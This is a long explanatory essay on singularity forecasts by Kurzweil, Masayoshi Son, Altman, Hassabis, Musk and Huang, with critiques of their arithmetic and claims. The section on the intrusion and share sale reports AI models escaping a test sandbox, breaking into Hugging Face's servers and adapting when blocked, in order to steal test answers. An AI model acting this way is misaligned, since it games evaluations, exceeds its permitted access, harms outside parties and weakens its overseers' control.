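In February 2009, Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, chairman of the X Prize Foundation, launched Singularity University, a nine-week summer course on fast-moving technologies, with shorter versions for executives. The launch release, reproduced in SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), named Google the first "Corporate Founder". IEEE Spectrum's *California Dreamin'*, a scathing column about the deal, said the title cost at least $250,000, while Digital Trends reported that Google gave $1 million. Both may be right, since the lower figure is a minimum. Google had $16 billion in cash at the time, so even the larger gift was like $3 from someone with $50,000 in the bank.

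Some reporters treated the gift as an endorsement. In the Financial Times, Gelles (2009) wrote that support from Google and NASA demonstrated "the growing mainstream acceptance" of Kurzweil's views, including his claim that AI would outstrip people before the middle of the century. But Chris DiBona, who managed Google's open-source programs, had praised the school's focus on "exponentially growing technologies" and the world's "grand challenges", and Vint Cerf, a Google vice president, had praised the idea of a network of future leaders. Neither man mentioned superhuman machines or gave a date, and the release uses the word "singularity" only in the school's name. NASA, which leased the school its premises, later issued a clarification (NASA, 2009) because an earlier release had caused confusion by calling NASA staff "Founders".

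Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, personally associated themselves with Singularity University, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The Center also lists Cisco, Nokia, Genentech and Autodesk as corporate founders, and nobody took these companies to be predicting the end of human dominance. When Google signed a new funding agreement in 2015, the university presented it as a way to admit students who could not afford the fees.

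Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering from 17 December 2012. The Next Web's *Renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google to work on machine learning* (2012) reported that he would work on machine learning and language processing. Engadget's *Ray Kurzweil becomes a Googler, named Director of Engineering* (2012) mentioned his prediction that computers might match people in 2029. Google did not adopt a date of its own when it funded a school or when it hired Kurzweil. Both decisions could be worthwhile even if his forecasts were wrong.

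### Why Son bought Arm

Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder and chief executive, explicitly linked his spending to the singularity. Alok Sama, a former SoftBank finance chief, recalls in CNBC's *SoftBank founder Son makes his biggest bet* (2025) that Son brought up the subject the first time he invited Sama to his home. *SoftBank's Search for Singularity* (Murray, 2016) reports that Son told shareholders in June 2016 that the singularity was coming and that AI would overtake human intelligence "in this century". He had postponed his retirement to guide SoftBank through the change, and his chosen successor left. A month later, SoftBank agreed to buy Arm for $32 billion, about 40% more than its market price.

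Arm designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies, which make the chips. Its technology was in the main chips of more than 95% of smartphones. In his letter for SoftBank's *Annual Report 2017* (2017), Son argued that machines would have to learn for themselves, that learning needs data, and that chips turn the sights, sounds and smells of the world into data. He expected Arm's chips to spread to running shoes, glasses and milk containers, and wrote that their data would "lead AI to the Singularity". So far, companies have trained the leading AI systems mostly on material from the internet rather than on data from such objects.

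The singularity was only one of Son's reasons for buying Arm. He told reporters in October 2016 that he had wanted the company for more than a decade but could not afford it, according to VentureBeat. To raise the money, he sold stakes in two game companies and some of his shares in Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. He called the singularity "the biggest theme in my view" and expected it within 30 years. But Arm would also profit from large sales of connected devices, even if no machine ever surpassed a human. The purchase is therefore better evidence that Son expected the chip market to grow than that he was sure when the singularity would come.

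Arm's managers were more restrained than their new owner. Simon Segars, then its chief executive, said only that more intelligent technology would improve people's lives. Arm's *The Path to a Trillion Connected Devices* described the company's future in terms of devices and security. Son addressed Arm's developer conference the same month, and Smith (2016), in *ARM TechCon 2016 Keynote Live Blog*, noted "no concrete details on tech, but a vision". Son's forecast depended on chips improving rapidly for another thirty years, but Arm's own researchers, who spoke next, warned that shrinking transistors would become a struggle and that many of the remaining improvements would work only once.

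SoftBank endorsed the singularity more clearly than Intel had. In its 2017 annual report, it named the singularity as the next stage of the company's history and predicted that AI would exceed human intelligence "within the next few decades". In his letter in the same report, Son allowed until the end of the century. The report also introduced the Vision Fund, which had commitments of over $93 billion, including $28 billion from SoftBank. By comparison, venture capitalists worldwide had raised $64 billion in all of 2016.

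### Counting transistors and neurons

Son gave his best-known version of the forecast at Mobile World Congress, a telecoms trade show in Barcelona, on 27 February 2017. He predicted that within 30 years a chip in a shoe would be smarter than its wearer. "This is why I spent $32 billion to acquire ARM," he said, according to Reuters' *SoftBank Predicts Big Things for ARM’s Internet of Things Business* (2017).

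He had been making the argument for years. SoftBank sets out an early version in its "Next 30-Year Vision" of 2010, which marked the company's thirtieth anniversary. Combined with his later remarks, it runs as follows:

1. A transistor is either on or off, and so is a brain cell, so the two can be counted against each other.
2. The human cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, has about 30 billion cells.
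3. A single chip will have more than 30 billion transistors in 2018.
4. Chips improve a millionfold in 30 years. This requires 20 doublings, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, or one doubling every 18 months.
5. By about 2048, one chip will therefore have a million times as many transistors as the brain has cells, and it will be far more intelligent.

The third step was close to correct. Nvidia's largest chip had 21 billion transistors in 2017 and its successor had 54 billion in 2020, so chips passed Son's threshold within about two years of his date. He said in 2010 that he had done the same calculation twenty years earlier and got the same answer, which would make it an impressive forecast.

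The fourth step is much less secure. Moore's law gives only 15 doublings in 30 years, a factor of about 33,000 instead of a million. Son's own slides, in SoftBank (2015), show 3 billion transistors in 2010, 30 billion in 2018 and 3 quadrillion in 2040. That is one doubling every 29 months up to 2018 and one every 16 months afterwards, so chips would have to start improving almost twice as fast just as engineers were running out of ways to shrink transistors.

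Growth in transistor counts has slowed. Each half of Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, has five times as many transistors as the 2017 chip; at Son's pace it would have 25 times as many. If the count keeps doubling about every three years, a chip in 2047 will have around 20 trillion transistors, about 1/1,500 of what his forecast requires. Manufacturers can get around this limit by using more silicon, but that makes the chip larger. The American company Cerebras sells a chip with four trillion transistors that is the size of a dinner plate, too big to fit in a shoe.

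Critics most often object to Son's neuron count. Futurism pointed out that many estimates put the number at 86 billion, nearly three times his figure. The difference matters little, since chips would make it up in a little over two years at the rate of progress he assumed. Most of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Son's figure was for the cerebrum, which has fewer than 20 billion, so it was too high.

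Counting synapses, the connections between neurons, makes a bigger difference. If the brain has a quadrillion of them, as Horgan estimated, a chip would need about 15 more doublings after 2018 to have as many transistors. That would take until about 2041 at Son's pace, still before his deadline, but until the 2060s at the pace since 2017.

But neither count compares equivalent things, because a transistor is a simple switch, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of others through connections whose strengths change as the brain learns. However, a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while a neuron fires a few hundred times at most. Even among brains, the number of neurons is a poor measure of intelligence. An African elephant has about 257 billion, three times as many as a person, so Son's method would rank it as the most intelligent animal.

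Son replied that the exact number was unimportant. People have had the same number of neurons for thousands of years, he said, while chips would have a million times more transistors in 30 years. This is a good answer to the objection that a miscount invalidates his forecast, since a growing number eventually passes a fixed one. But it does not explain how more transistors would produce more intelligence, and his calculation includes no date for the software.

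### An IQ of 10,000

Son said that the chip of the future would have an IQ of 10,000, compared with 100 for the average person. Psychologists construct the IQ scale by ranking people, with the average set at 100 and each standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores are spread, set at 15 points. The highest scorer among eight billion people would get about 195. An IQ of 10,000 is 660 standard deviations above the average, so no human population could be large enough to give the score a meaning. The scale also has no true zero, so a score of 10,000 would not mean a hundred times the average person's intelligence, just as a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70.

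SoftBank's slides showed an IQ scale marked in the correct steps of 15, with Albert Einstein at 190, Leonardo da Vinci at 205 and AI at 10,000. Leonardo's score can't have come from a test, since he died almost four centuries before anyone devised one. Son also never explained how a millionfold increase in transistors would produce a hundredfold increase in IQ.

Reporters also got the numbers wrong. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) gave the future IQ as 1,000 times the human average, which is ten times too high. Total Telecom reported that chips would have 30 times more transistors in 30 years, a much smaller increase than Son forecast. Son probably meant only that the machines would be unimaginably intelligent, but the IQ figure made this sound like a measurement.

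### How the dates moved

Son's forecasts have come much closer since 2010. The table sets them beside what SoftBank was buying or financing at about the same time.

| When | What Son expected | Year implied | SoftBank's deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2010 | Machines more capable than the human brain "within the next 300 years" | By 2310 | Planned stakes in 5,000 companies |
| June 2016 | AI overtakes human intelligence in this century | By 2100 | Arm, $32 billion |
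| February 2017 | Singularity within 30 years | By 2047 | Vision Fund; OneWeb, a satellite company |
| Mid-2023 | Singularity within a decade; AI at 10,000 times the sum of human intelligence in "a few decades" | By 2033; 2040s or later | Return to investing after a year of cuts; Arm's stock market listing |
| June 2024 | AGI in under ten years; superintelligence in about ten | By 2034; about 2034 | Wayve (self-driving cars), Graphcore (AI chips), a first $2.2 billion for OpenAI |
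| June 2025 | Superintelligence in about ten years | About 2035 | Up to $32.2 billion in total for OpenAI; the chip designer Ampere, $6.5 billion |
| June 2026 | Aims to achieve superintelligence in his seventies | 2027 to 2037 | Plans for four AI-related businesses |

The largest change came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In his letter for SoftBank's 2023 annual report (SoftBank, 2023), Son wrote that he talked with OpenAI's GPT-4 every day and that it had passed the American bar exam. He no longer relied on transistor counts. Watching a program learn to reason about law was a fair reason to expect human-level AI sooner, as many other forecasters did. In the same letter, Son announced that SoftBank would stop conserving cash and go "on the offensive".

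In SoftBank (2024), Masayoshi Son made a new argument that superintelligence would change society dramatically but AGI, which he defined as AI about as capable as a human genius, would not. He said superintelligence would arise when many AGIs stimulated one another to improve. This resembles Good's intelligence explosion, and neither argument gives a date. At the shareholders' meeting that June, Son predicted AI "one to 10 times smarter than humans" by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035, according to AI News (2024). Reuters' *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions* (2024) reported that he also called everything SoftBank had done until then "a warm up" for superintelligence.

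Son kept the number 10,000 through all these changes but applied it to different things. In 2017 it was an IQ, in 2023 a multiple of the intelligence of all people combined, and in 2024 a multiple of human intelligence. If he had a single person in mind in 2024, the new target was billions of times lower than his 2023 target, which could explain much of the drop from "a few decades" to ten years.

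Son's date for superintelligence has hardly changed since 2024. In June 2026 he told shareholders that he would lead SoftBank for another 10 to 15 years and aim to achieve superintelligence in his seventies, according to Jiji Press' *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade*. This is as much a career goal as a forecast, and it allows any year up to 2037, since he was born in August 1957.

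### How others judged him

Journalists took Son more seriously than his arithmetic justified, mainly because of the money he was investing. The Japan Times described his Barcelona speech as "more than idle talk" and listed his recent deals. CIO Dive observed that he had "good reason to promote AI's capabilities" after buying Arm. Jennifer Belissent, an analyst at the research firm Forrester who heard the speech, said it set the scene for "a Marvel movie". She thought the number of devices mattered less than what people could learn from their data, a milder form of the objection to counting transistors.

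A Reuters columnist called Son "a one-man bubble-maker" in October 2017 because the Vision Fund was likely to inflate the prices of technology companies. Fortune (2017) quoted the charge but argued that the money was "not bad". Quartz reported that the fund had baffled Silicon Valley investors. It called the 2010 presentation a vision "fitting for a madman" but acknowledged that SoftBank had since laid some of the groundwork for it. No singularity researcher is known to have published a reply to Son's transistor argument.

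Shareholders have been cautious as well. In June 2025, SoftBank's assets after debts were worth about ¥31 trillion, but its shares were worth only ¥14 trillion in total (SoftBank, 2025). The gap shows that investors gave Son no extra credit for his plan to become the leading supplier of superintelligence. It doesn't measure how many of them doubt that superintelligence is coming, because holding companies often trade for less than their assets.

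Arm is the best evidence in defence of Son's record. CNBC reported that the company was worth more than $145 billion by August 2025, though critics had thought he overpaid for it. In its 2024 report, SoftBank put the return at ten times its investment, but that figure excludes about ¥1 trillion it borrowed for the deal. On the full price of ¥3.3 trillion, the return was about 7.5 times, which is still excellent for eight years.

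Son also deserves credit for describing how AI would work, a better forecast than any he derived from the number of transistors. In 2010 he predicted "brain computers" that would gather data and program themselves. That is a fair outline of today's trained neural networks, and he gave it two years before a neural network won the image-recognition contest that persuaded most researchers the approach worked.

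Arm's success does not confirm Son's date for superintelligence. Its value rose because customers wanted its designs for phones, data centres and AI systems, and they would have wanted them whenever superintelligence was due. Son also agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia in September 2020, and SoftBank kept it only because regulators objected. He has since pointed out that the sale would have made SoftBank a major shareholder in Nvidia, so he might have profited from the AI boom either way.

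Many of Son's other bets on the future failed. In 2020, SoftBank stopped making Pepper, a humanoid robot it advertised as able to read emotions. OneWeb filed for bankruptcy the same year. The Vision Fund lost billions of dollars, partly on the office-rental company WeWork. Son says he wanted to invest in OpenAI as early as 2019, but Microsoft became its main backer. A former Vision Fund executive told CNBC that by 2021 and 2022, when companies like OpenAI were ready for large investments, Son "had used all his ammunition" on five or six hundred others.

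## AI company heads who say the singularity has begun

Intel and SoftBank placed the singularity years or decades ahead. Since June 2025, some heads of leading AI companies have said it has already begun. Unlike a forecast for 2047, readers can check this claim now, provided the speaker explains what has begun. Sam Altman of OpenAI gave the fullest explanation, in an essay he wrote a year before his podcast remark.

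### Altman's gradual takeoff

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post, that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. He added that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence".

Sam Altman thought several feedback loops had started. Researchers were using AI to find ideas for better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he conceded that this was different from an AI rewriting its own code without human help. AI products were also attracting money, which paid for more data centres. He expected that people would later build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and that those robots would then mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produced more robots and chips.

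Some readers took Altman to be claiming more than his essay says. In Fortune, *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) described the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman's essay doesn't define the term that way, and his word "larval" suggests something well short of that point.

Altman called this singularity gentle because people quickly get used to each advance. In his example, people who are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon ask when it will write a beautiful novel. He described progress as one smooth exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit".

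This explains why life can still feel normal during very fast progress, but it also makes the start of a takeoff hard to identify. If some measure of AI's ability doubles every year, the next twelve months will always add as much as all the earlier years put together. This was as true in 1996 as it is in 2026. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, made the same point in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He said that every point on an exponential curve seems critical to the people living through it, and he thought treating that impression as evidence was a very bad idea. To date the takeoff to 2025 instead of 1995, Altman needs to identify something that changed in between, and his best candidate is the help AI now gives to AI researchers.

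A gradual singularity could still be very fast. Altman wrote that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or even in a month. Doing it in a year would be a tenfold speed-up, the same as Forethought's century of progress in a decade, and doing it in a month would be a 120-fold speed-up.

The singularity could also end badly. Altman expected living through it to feel "impressive but manageable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, saw no basis for this and offered chess as a warning. After computers overtook the best players, a human and a computer working together could briefly still beat a computer alone, but then the human stopped adding anything. If other work follows the same course, people may find AI very helpful until it can do the work without them.

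### The predictions for 2025, 2026 and 2027

Altman tied one development to each year. He wrote that 2025 had already brought "agents that can do real cognitive work", meaning AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, and that programming would never be the same. This was more a description than a forecast, and it has held up for programming. OpenAI's rival Anthropic now reports that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its own software.

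He made a weaker argument when he wrote that scientists already described themselves as two or three times more productive. The economist Robin Hanson asked why their wages had not doubled or tripled. Wages can take years to catch up with productivity, so the question doesn't refute the claim. But scientists' own impressions are poor evidence, because someone can finish tasks twice as fast without making twice as many discoveries.

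Altman forecast that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". That came true, at least in mathematics. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that in July, Anthropic's Fable 5 helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about which polynomial maps can be reversed by other polynomial maps. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London called it "a big day" after the result passed checking. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that OpenAI also credits its model Astra with solving or substantially advancing ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

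But the forecast was not very daring. A month before the essay, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, an AI system that found a way to multiply certain four-by-four matrices in 48 steps instead of 49. Some people would already have called that a novel insight. Altman deserves more credit for the scale of what followed than for the prediction itself.

Altman's forecast for 2027, which is still open, was that the year "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world". Taken literally, this had already happened by 2008, when Intel's robot Herb was picking up mugs. Altman presumably meant robots that can handle unfamiliar jobs in unfamiliar places, a much bolder prediction, but he did not write that, and "may" commits him to very little. By July 2026, The Indian Express was reporting that he had predicted such robots would be "commonplace" by 2027, a stronger claim than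 he made. Rattner's forecast was also overstated when it was retold in 2008.

Altman was vaguer about the 2030s. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant", but also wrote that people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz pointed out that people did all those things in 1000 BCE, so the reassurance is little more than a prediction that people will still be alive.

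### What the company heads said in 2026

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its rival xAI, has argued since January 2026 that the singularity has arrived. The best-documented statements by company heads came between May and July.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Words | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, closing Google's developer conference | "We're at the foothills of the singularity" | Agents and coding tools that are starting to work; faster science and mathematics |
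| 22 July | Musk, answering a post on the social network X | "We are in the Singularity" | The other post, which was about recent AI advances |
| 25 July | Altman, on the podcast *Relentless* | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | The pace of progress over the past decade |
| Late July | Musk, on X | "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." | Superhuman performance at "many things" |

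Hassabis chose his line about the foothills of the singularity deliberately, telling Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that his team had "debated it back and forth". He then defined the singularity as "the era that we're in". Under that definition, his claim cannot be false. The definition also fits awkwardly with his metaphor, because people in the foothills have not yet reached the mountain. Of the usual meanings of "singularity", the start of runaway progress best fits his evidence about agents and coding.

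He repeated the line at a Stanford event, saying that in ten years people will realise they were standing in the foothills in 2026 (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). This version is easier to test because it predicts how people will see 2026 in hindsight, which they can check in 2036.

Musk's late-July post comes closest to the idea that machines have exceeded human intelligence. But being superhuman at many things is too low a standard, since calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades. Musk gives no reason of his own in his 22 July post. Shivam presents that post as an endorsement of Altman's framing, although Musk wrote it three days before the podcast came out.

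Altman made his remark when the podcast's host asked what drives him. "This is the moment," he said, recalling that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had discussed superintelligence over lunch without taking it very seriously. He said AI had followed an exponential curve with no single tipping point, which contradicts his description of 2026 as one of "those decisive periods where the curve can go one way or another".

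The decision he had in mind was political. He said the fight of the moment was "AI authoritarianism or liberty", and that people had always lost in the long run when they traded liberty for safety. In the 2025 essay he had put safety first, planning to solve the alignment problem (making AI systems reliably act on what people really want over the long term) before making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

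Altman's other predictions help show what he meant by "singularity". Mint reports that he had earlier predicted AI would surpass human intelligence in most fields by 2030. According to Shivam, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out to Business Insider that a month before the podcast, Altman had said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Russell concluded that Altman himself does not believe the threshold has been met.

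Unless Altman has privately dropped both dates, he can't have meant that machines already surpass people or already drive their own improvement. He must have meant the early part of the gradual process he described in his essay. His remark did not move any of his dates forward.

Other company heads avoid the word "singularity". Jensen Huang of Nvidia has dismissed talk of it as "made up", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential". Amodei's phrase fits the smooth curve Altman describes better than "singularity" does, because an exponential curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

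### The intrusion and the share sale

Altman's remark came out days after OpenAI disclosed a serious security failure. The company had been testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity*, the models used a previously unknown flaw in their sealed test environment to reach the internet, and on 11 July they broke into the production servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models were trying to do well in the test by stealing the answers.

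The timing made the remark sound like a comment on the intrusion. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argued in the university's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that describing the models as having gone rogue benefits OpenAI, because it makes the technology seem impressive and excuses the engineers who failed to contain it. Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the test environment had been badly built and that the incident was not evidence of superintelligence.

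OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in 2026, and investors may pay more for a company that seems to be at the centre of a historic change. Crowcroft accused Musk and the AI companies of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat". The share sale can't fully explain Altman's view, because he had published much the same claim thirteen months earlier, but it is a reason to look for evidence beyond his word.

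### The case for saying it has begun

No one can name the day the Industrial Revolution started, but an English cotton spinner who thought in 1790 that an enormous change was under way would have been right, even though most people still lived much as their grandparents had. Hassabis expects AGI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and to arrive ten times faster. If the singularity is a similar process, it could have begun even though daily life looks ordinary and experts cannot agree on a starting date.

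AI is also helping to improve AI, as even some sceptics accept. Riemer and Peter grant that models generate training data and write code for the systems around them. Crowcroft thinks the point at which most improvements in AI come from using AI is "slowly arriving". AI companies are also releasing new models faster. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, but in 2026 it has released a leading model about every 60 days. Release frequency is an uncertain measure of progress, because a company can call a small improvement a new model.

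Some experienced researchers have changed jobs because they expect AI to take over more of the work of AI research. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several colleagues in August to start Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up and eventually automate machine learning research. Axios called the changes at Google the clearest institutional evidence yet that the people building AI see something extraordinary approaching. The changes are good evidence of what those people believe. But in July, more than 1,100 researchers at the leading companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development in case automated research begins to compound too fast, which they treated as a possibility that had not yet occurred.

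A few outsiders support Altman. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Has the AI Singularity Already Arrived?* (2026), Yaniv Romano, a professor at the Technion in Israel, thought the singularity might have been reached because AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. This evidence comes from only one field, though a demanding one.

The gradual view may be too broad. Crowcroft remarked, much as Szabo had in 2011, that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint, and in computing since the first compilers. If AI's help with research marks the start of a singularity, supporters of this view need to explain why the singularity did not start with compilers.

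AI now helps with far more of AI research than it used to, as these company heads could point out, but that doesn't show that the process will run away. In the first few rounds of Yudkowsky's chain reaction, a process that will die out looks much like one that will keep growing. People would expect AI to do part of AI research at the beginning of either.

### What the critics replied

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, answered within days. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, none of the company heads had defined the singularity. He had missed Hassabis's definition in May, but "the era that we're in" would hardly have satisfied him. The lack of a definition is his best objection to Altman, because if wonders are always becoming routine, any new ability can count as another sign that the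 singularity has begun, and no result would count against it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) raised the same problem in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*.

Marcus then tried several definitions and found that AI met none of them. One was that technology has escaped human control. He said people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off", and that a person at OpenAI had started the Hugging Face test with the normal safeguards removed. He is right that OpenAI was able to stop its models, but he overstates how much control it had. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions over several days by the attackers, who had gained a foothold outside OpenAI's systems and changed tactics whenever a route was blocked. James Barrat, who has long warned about AI, took the intrusion as proof that AI had "slipped from our control". More accurately, OpenAI lost control for a while and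 then regained it.

This objection doesn't apply to Altman's gradual definition, which doesn't require anyone to have lost control. Marcus's test of general ability doesn't refute Altman either. Marcus and the AI researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and making a Nobel-worthy discovery. By Marcus's count, current AI can do at most two. This is strong evidence against the claim that machines have already overtaken people in general ability, but Altman expects that to happen by 2030, so a low score in 2026 doesn't contradict him.

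Marcus also noted that some employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring people again. The rehiring shows that those firms expected too much too soon, but it is about as consistent with the early years of a slow takeoff as with no takeoff, and Altman's essay gives no way to tell the two apart. Marcus thought Hassabis's "foothills" was the safer description.

Riemer and Peter questioned the idea of machines surpassing people. They argued that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are both climbing, because AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails at some things any child can do. The examples may change as AI improves, but the argument does not depend on any particular failure. A machine could pass every test people think of and still have a very different mix of abilities from a person.

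This argument applies directly to Musk's claim that AI is "superhuman at many things", since a machine can do many things better than people without being ahead overall. Altman's gradual version is mostly unaffected, because a feedback loop in AI research needs machines that are good at AI research, however they compare with people at cooking or law.

Their other argument is directly about the loop. A model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the experience. To get a smarter model, people have to start another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of chips.

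This rules out a machine that rewrites itself as it runs, but Good imagined a machine designing a better one, which is possible even if each machine stays the same for its whole life. It matters more that people still start every round, choose the research goals and check the results, so the loop is not closed. Altman admitted this in 2025 when he called the loop larval. Riemer and Peter have shown that the process is incomplete, but Altman was claiming only that it had started.

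Several critics added that AI has no goals of its own. The economist Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto said that AI systems "do not want anything". Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group thought a real singularity would include AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. These points are reasonable for the Hugging Face intrusion, where the models were pursuing a task people had given them, but they matter less to the singularity because a company can give its AI the goal of building a better AI.

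Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, came closest to agreeing with Altman. He told Business Insider that AI was showing the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing current AI to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

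An AI research assistant that can't learn continually is still useful, especially if engineers leave it good notes. Engineers can also train the next model on what they learned from the last one, so the lack of continual learning slows AI self-improvement but doesn't stop it. Bostrom's "first stirrings" and Altman's "larval version" describe nearly the same situation, and the two men differ mainly over whether to call it a singularity.

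Bostrom also gave a less comfortable reading of Altman's black hole comparison. Someone who falls through an event horizon is permanently cut off from the rest of the universe, but everything still seems the same to them. If the singularity is like that, people could already have crossed it even though life in 2026 seems ordinary. But Altman would have no special way of knowing this, because he is falling in with everyone else. Physicists can calculate where a black hole's horizon lies from its mass and spin, but nobody has a comparable formula for AI.

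## Nvidia's chief executive against the singularity

In the summer of 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, dismissed talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up", according to The Week, a few months after saying that AGI already existed. Nvidia designs most of the chips that companies use to train and run AI, so Huang profits when demand for AI grows. That might seem to give him as good a reason to promote the singularity as Intel had in 2008.

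Huang made the statements discussed here before November 2026, when he resigned over an alleged spy scandal unrelated to them. Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, according to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

### Selling a tool

Huang describes AI as a tool that makes people more productive. In March 2026 he told the *All-In* podcast that he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write and that sellers charge for. Jacobs (2026) quotes the remark in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*. Spending that minimum would raise the cost of the engineer to $750,000, so the employer would break even only if the engineer's output rose by about half. This is a bold claim about productivity, but it could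 come true without any machine surpassing people. Producing that many tokens would also take a great many chips.

He also distinguishes a job from the tasks it involves. On the *No Priors* podcast in January, he said that a waiter takes orders, but the job is to give customers a great experience. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*, he would be delighted if none of Nvidia's software engineers wrote code, because their job is to solve problems. He expected robots to fill factory jobs that employers can't fill now, and to create a large repair industry. TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'* reports that he called the robots "AI immigrants".

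This account works only if people keep some part of the job that machines can't do better. Mowshowitz's example of chess gives reason to doubt that they always will, because human partners soon stopped adding anything to the computer's play.

Huang doesn't rely on Moore's law either, though Rattner's keynote did. In a March 2026 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, published as *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he said that the law "has largely slowed". Nvidia is responding by redesigning chips, networks, cooling and software together, so that a job spread over 10,000 computers might run a million times faster. Slower progress in transistors therefore gives customers a reason to buy whole systems from Nvidia.

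### AGI in five years, then AGI now

Huang's statements about the future of AI use several different standards.

| When | What he said | What he meant by it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | AGI in about five years | AI that does well on every test people can list |
| January 2026 | "God AI just doesn't exist" | One system that masters human language, genomes, molecules, proteins and physics |
| March 2026 | "I think we've achieved AGI" | AI that could build a company worth over $1 billion, even briefly |
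| Summer 2026 | Talk of the singularity is "made up" | Not defined in The Week's report |
| September 2026 | A "0% chance" that the world ends in 2030 | A catastrophe by a particular date |

His 2024 forecast, made at a Stanford economic forum, was the most careful. At the time, AI could pass bar exams but struggled with specialised medical tests, and he expected it to pass all of them within five years. He added that AGI might be much further away under other definitions, because scientists disagree about how minds work and engineers need a defined goal.

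The podcaster Lex Fridman offered Huang a different standard in March 2026. He asked when an AI could essentially do Huang's job by starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied, pointing out that Fridman had said a billion but hadn't said "forever". He imagined AI agents launching an app or a digital influencer that became an instant success and faded after a couple of months. He then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

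Fridman's test, which Fortune (2026) called "very unusual", contains two tests. Huang said no to the first, whether AI can do his job, since his job is running Nvidia. He said yes only to the second, whether AI could create something that investors would briefly value at $1 billion. Nvidia was worth about 5,300 times that much in September. A short-lived hit would also be weak evidence of general intelligence, because people have become rich from fads without being good at anything else. Huang's AGI date moved from about 2029 to 2026 at least partly because the definition had changed.

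Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, for the second time that year. TechSpot objected in its headline, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, that he sells the chips used for AI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, examined why the market didn't react. Economists who study explosive growth watch real interest rates (rates after inflation). People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push those rates up. Low rates would suggest that investors don't expect a singularity soon, but they wouldn't contradict the March version of Huang's claim, because a program that can run a fad for two months would hardly change world economic growth.

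Huang has claimed both that AGI exists and that the singularity is made up, so press coverage has put him on both sides. Shivam listed his March remark first among four "declarations" by AI leaders who invoked the singularity, although the same article explains that AGI is a different event that might come before a singularity. The Week placed him among the sceptics.

### Can there be AGI without a singularity?

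Huang can consistently believe that AGI is here and that the singularity is fiction, provided that AGI doesn't set off a runaway.

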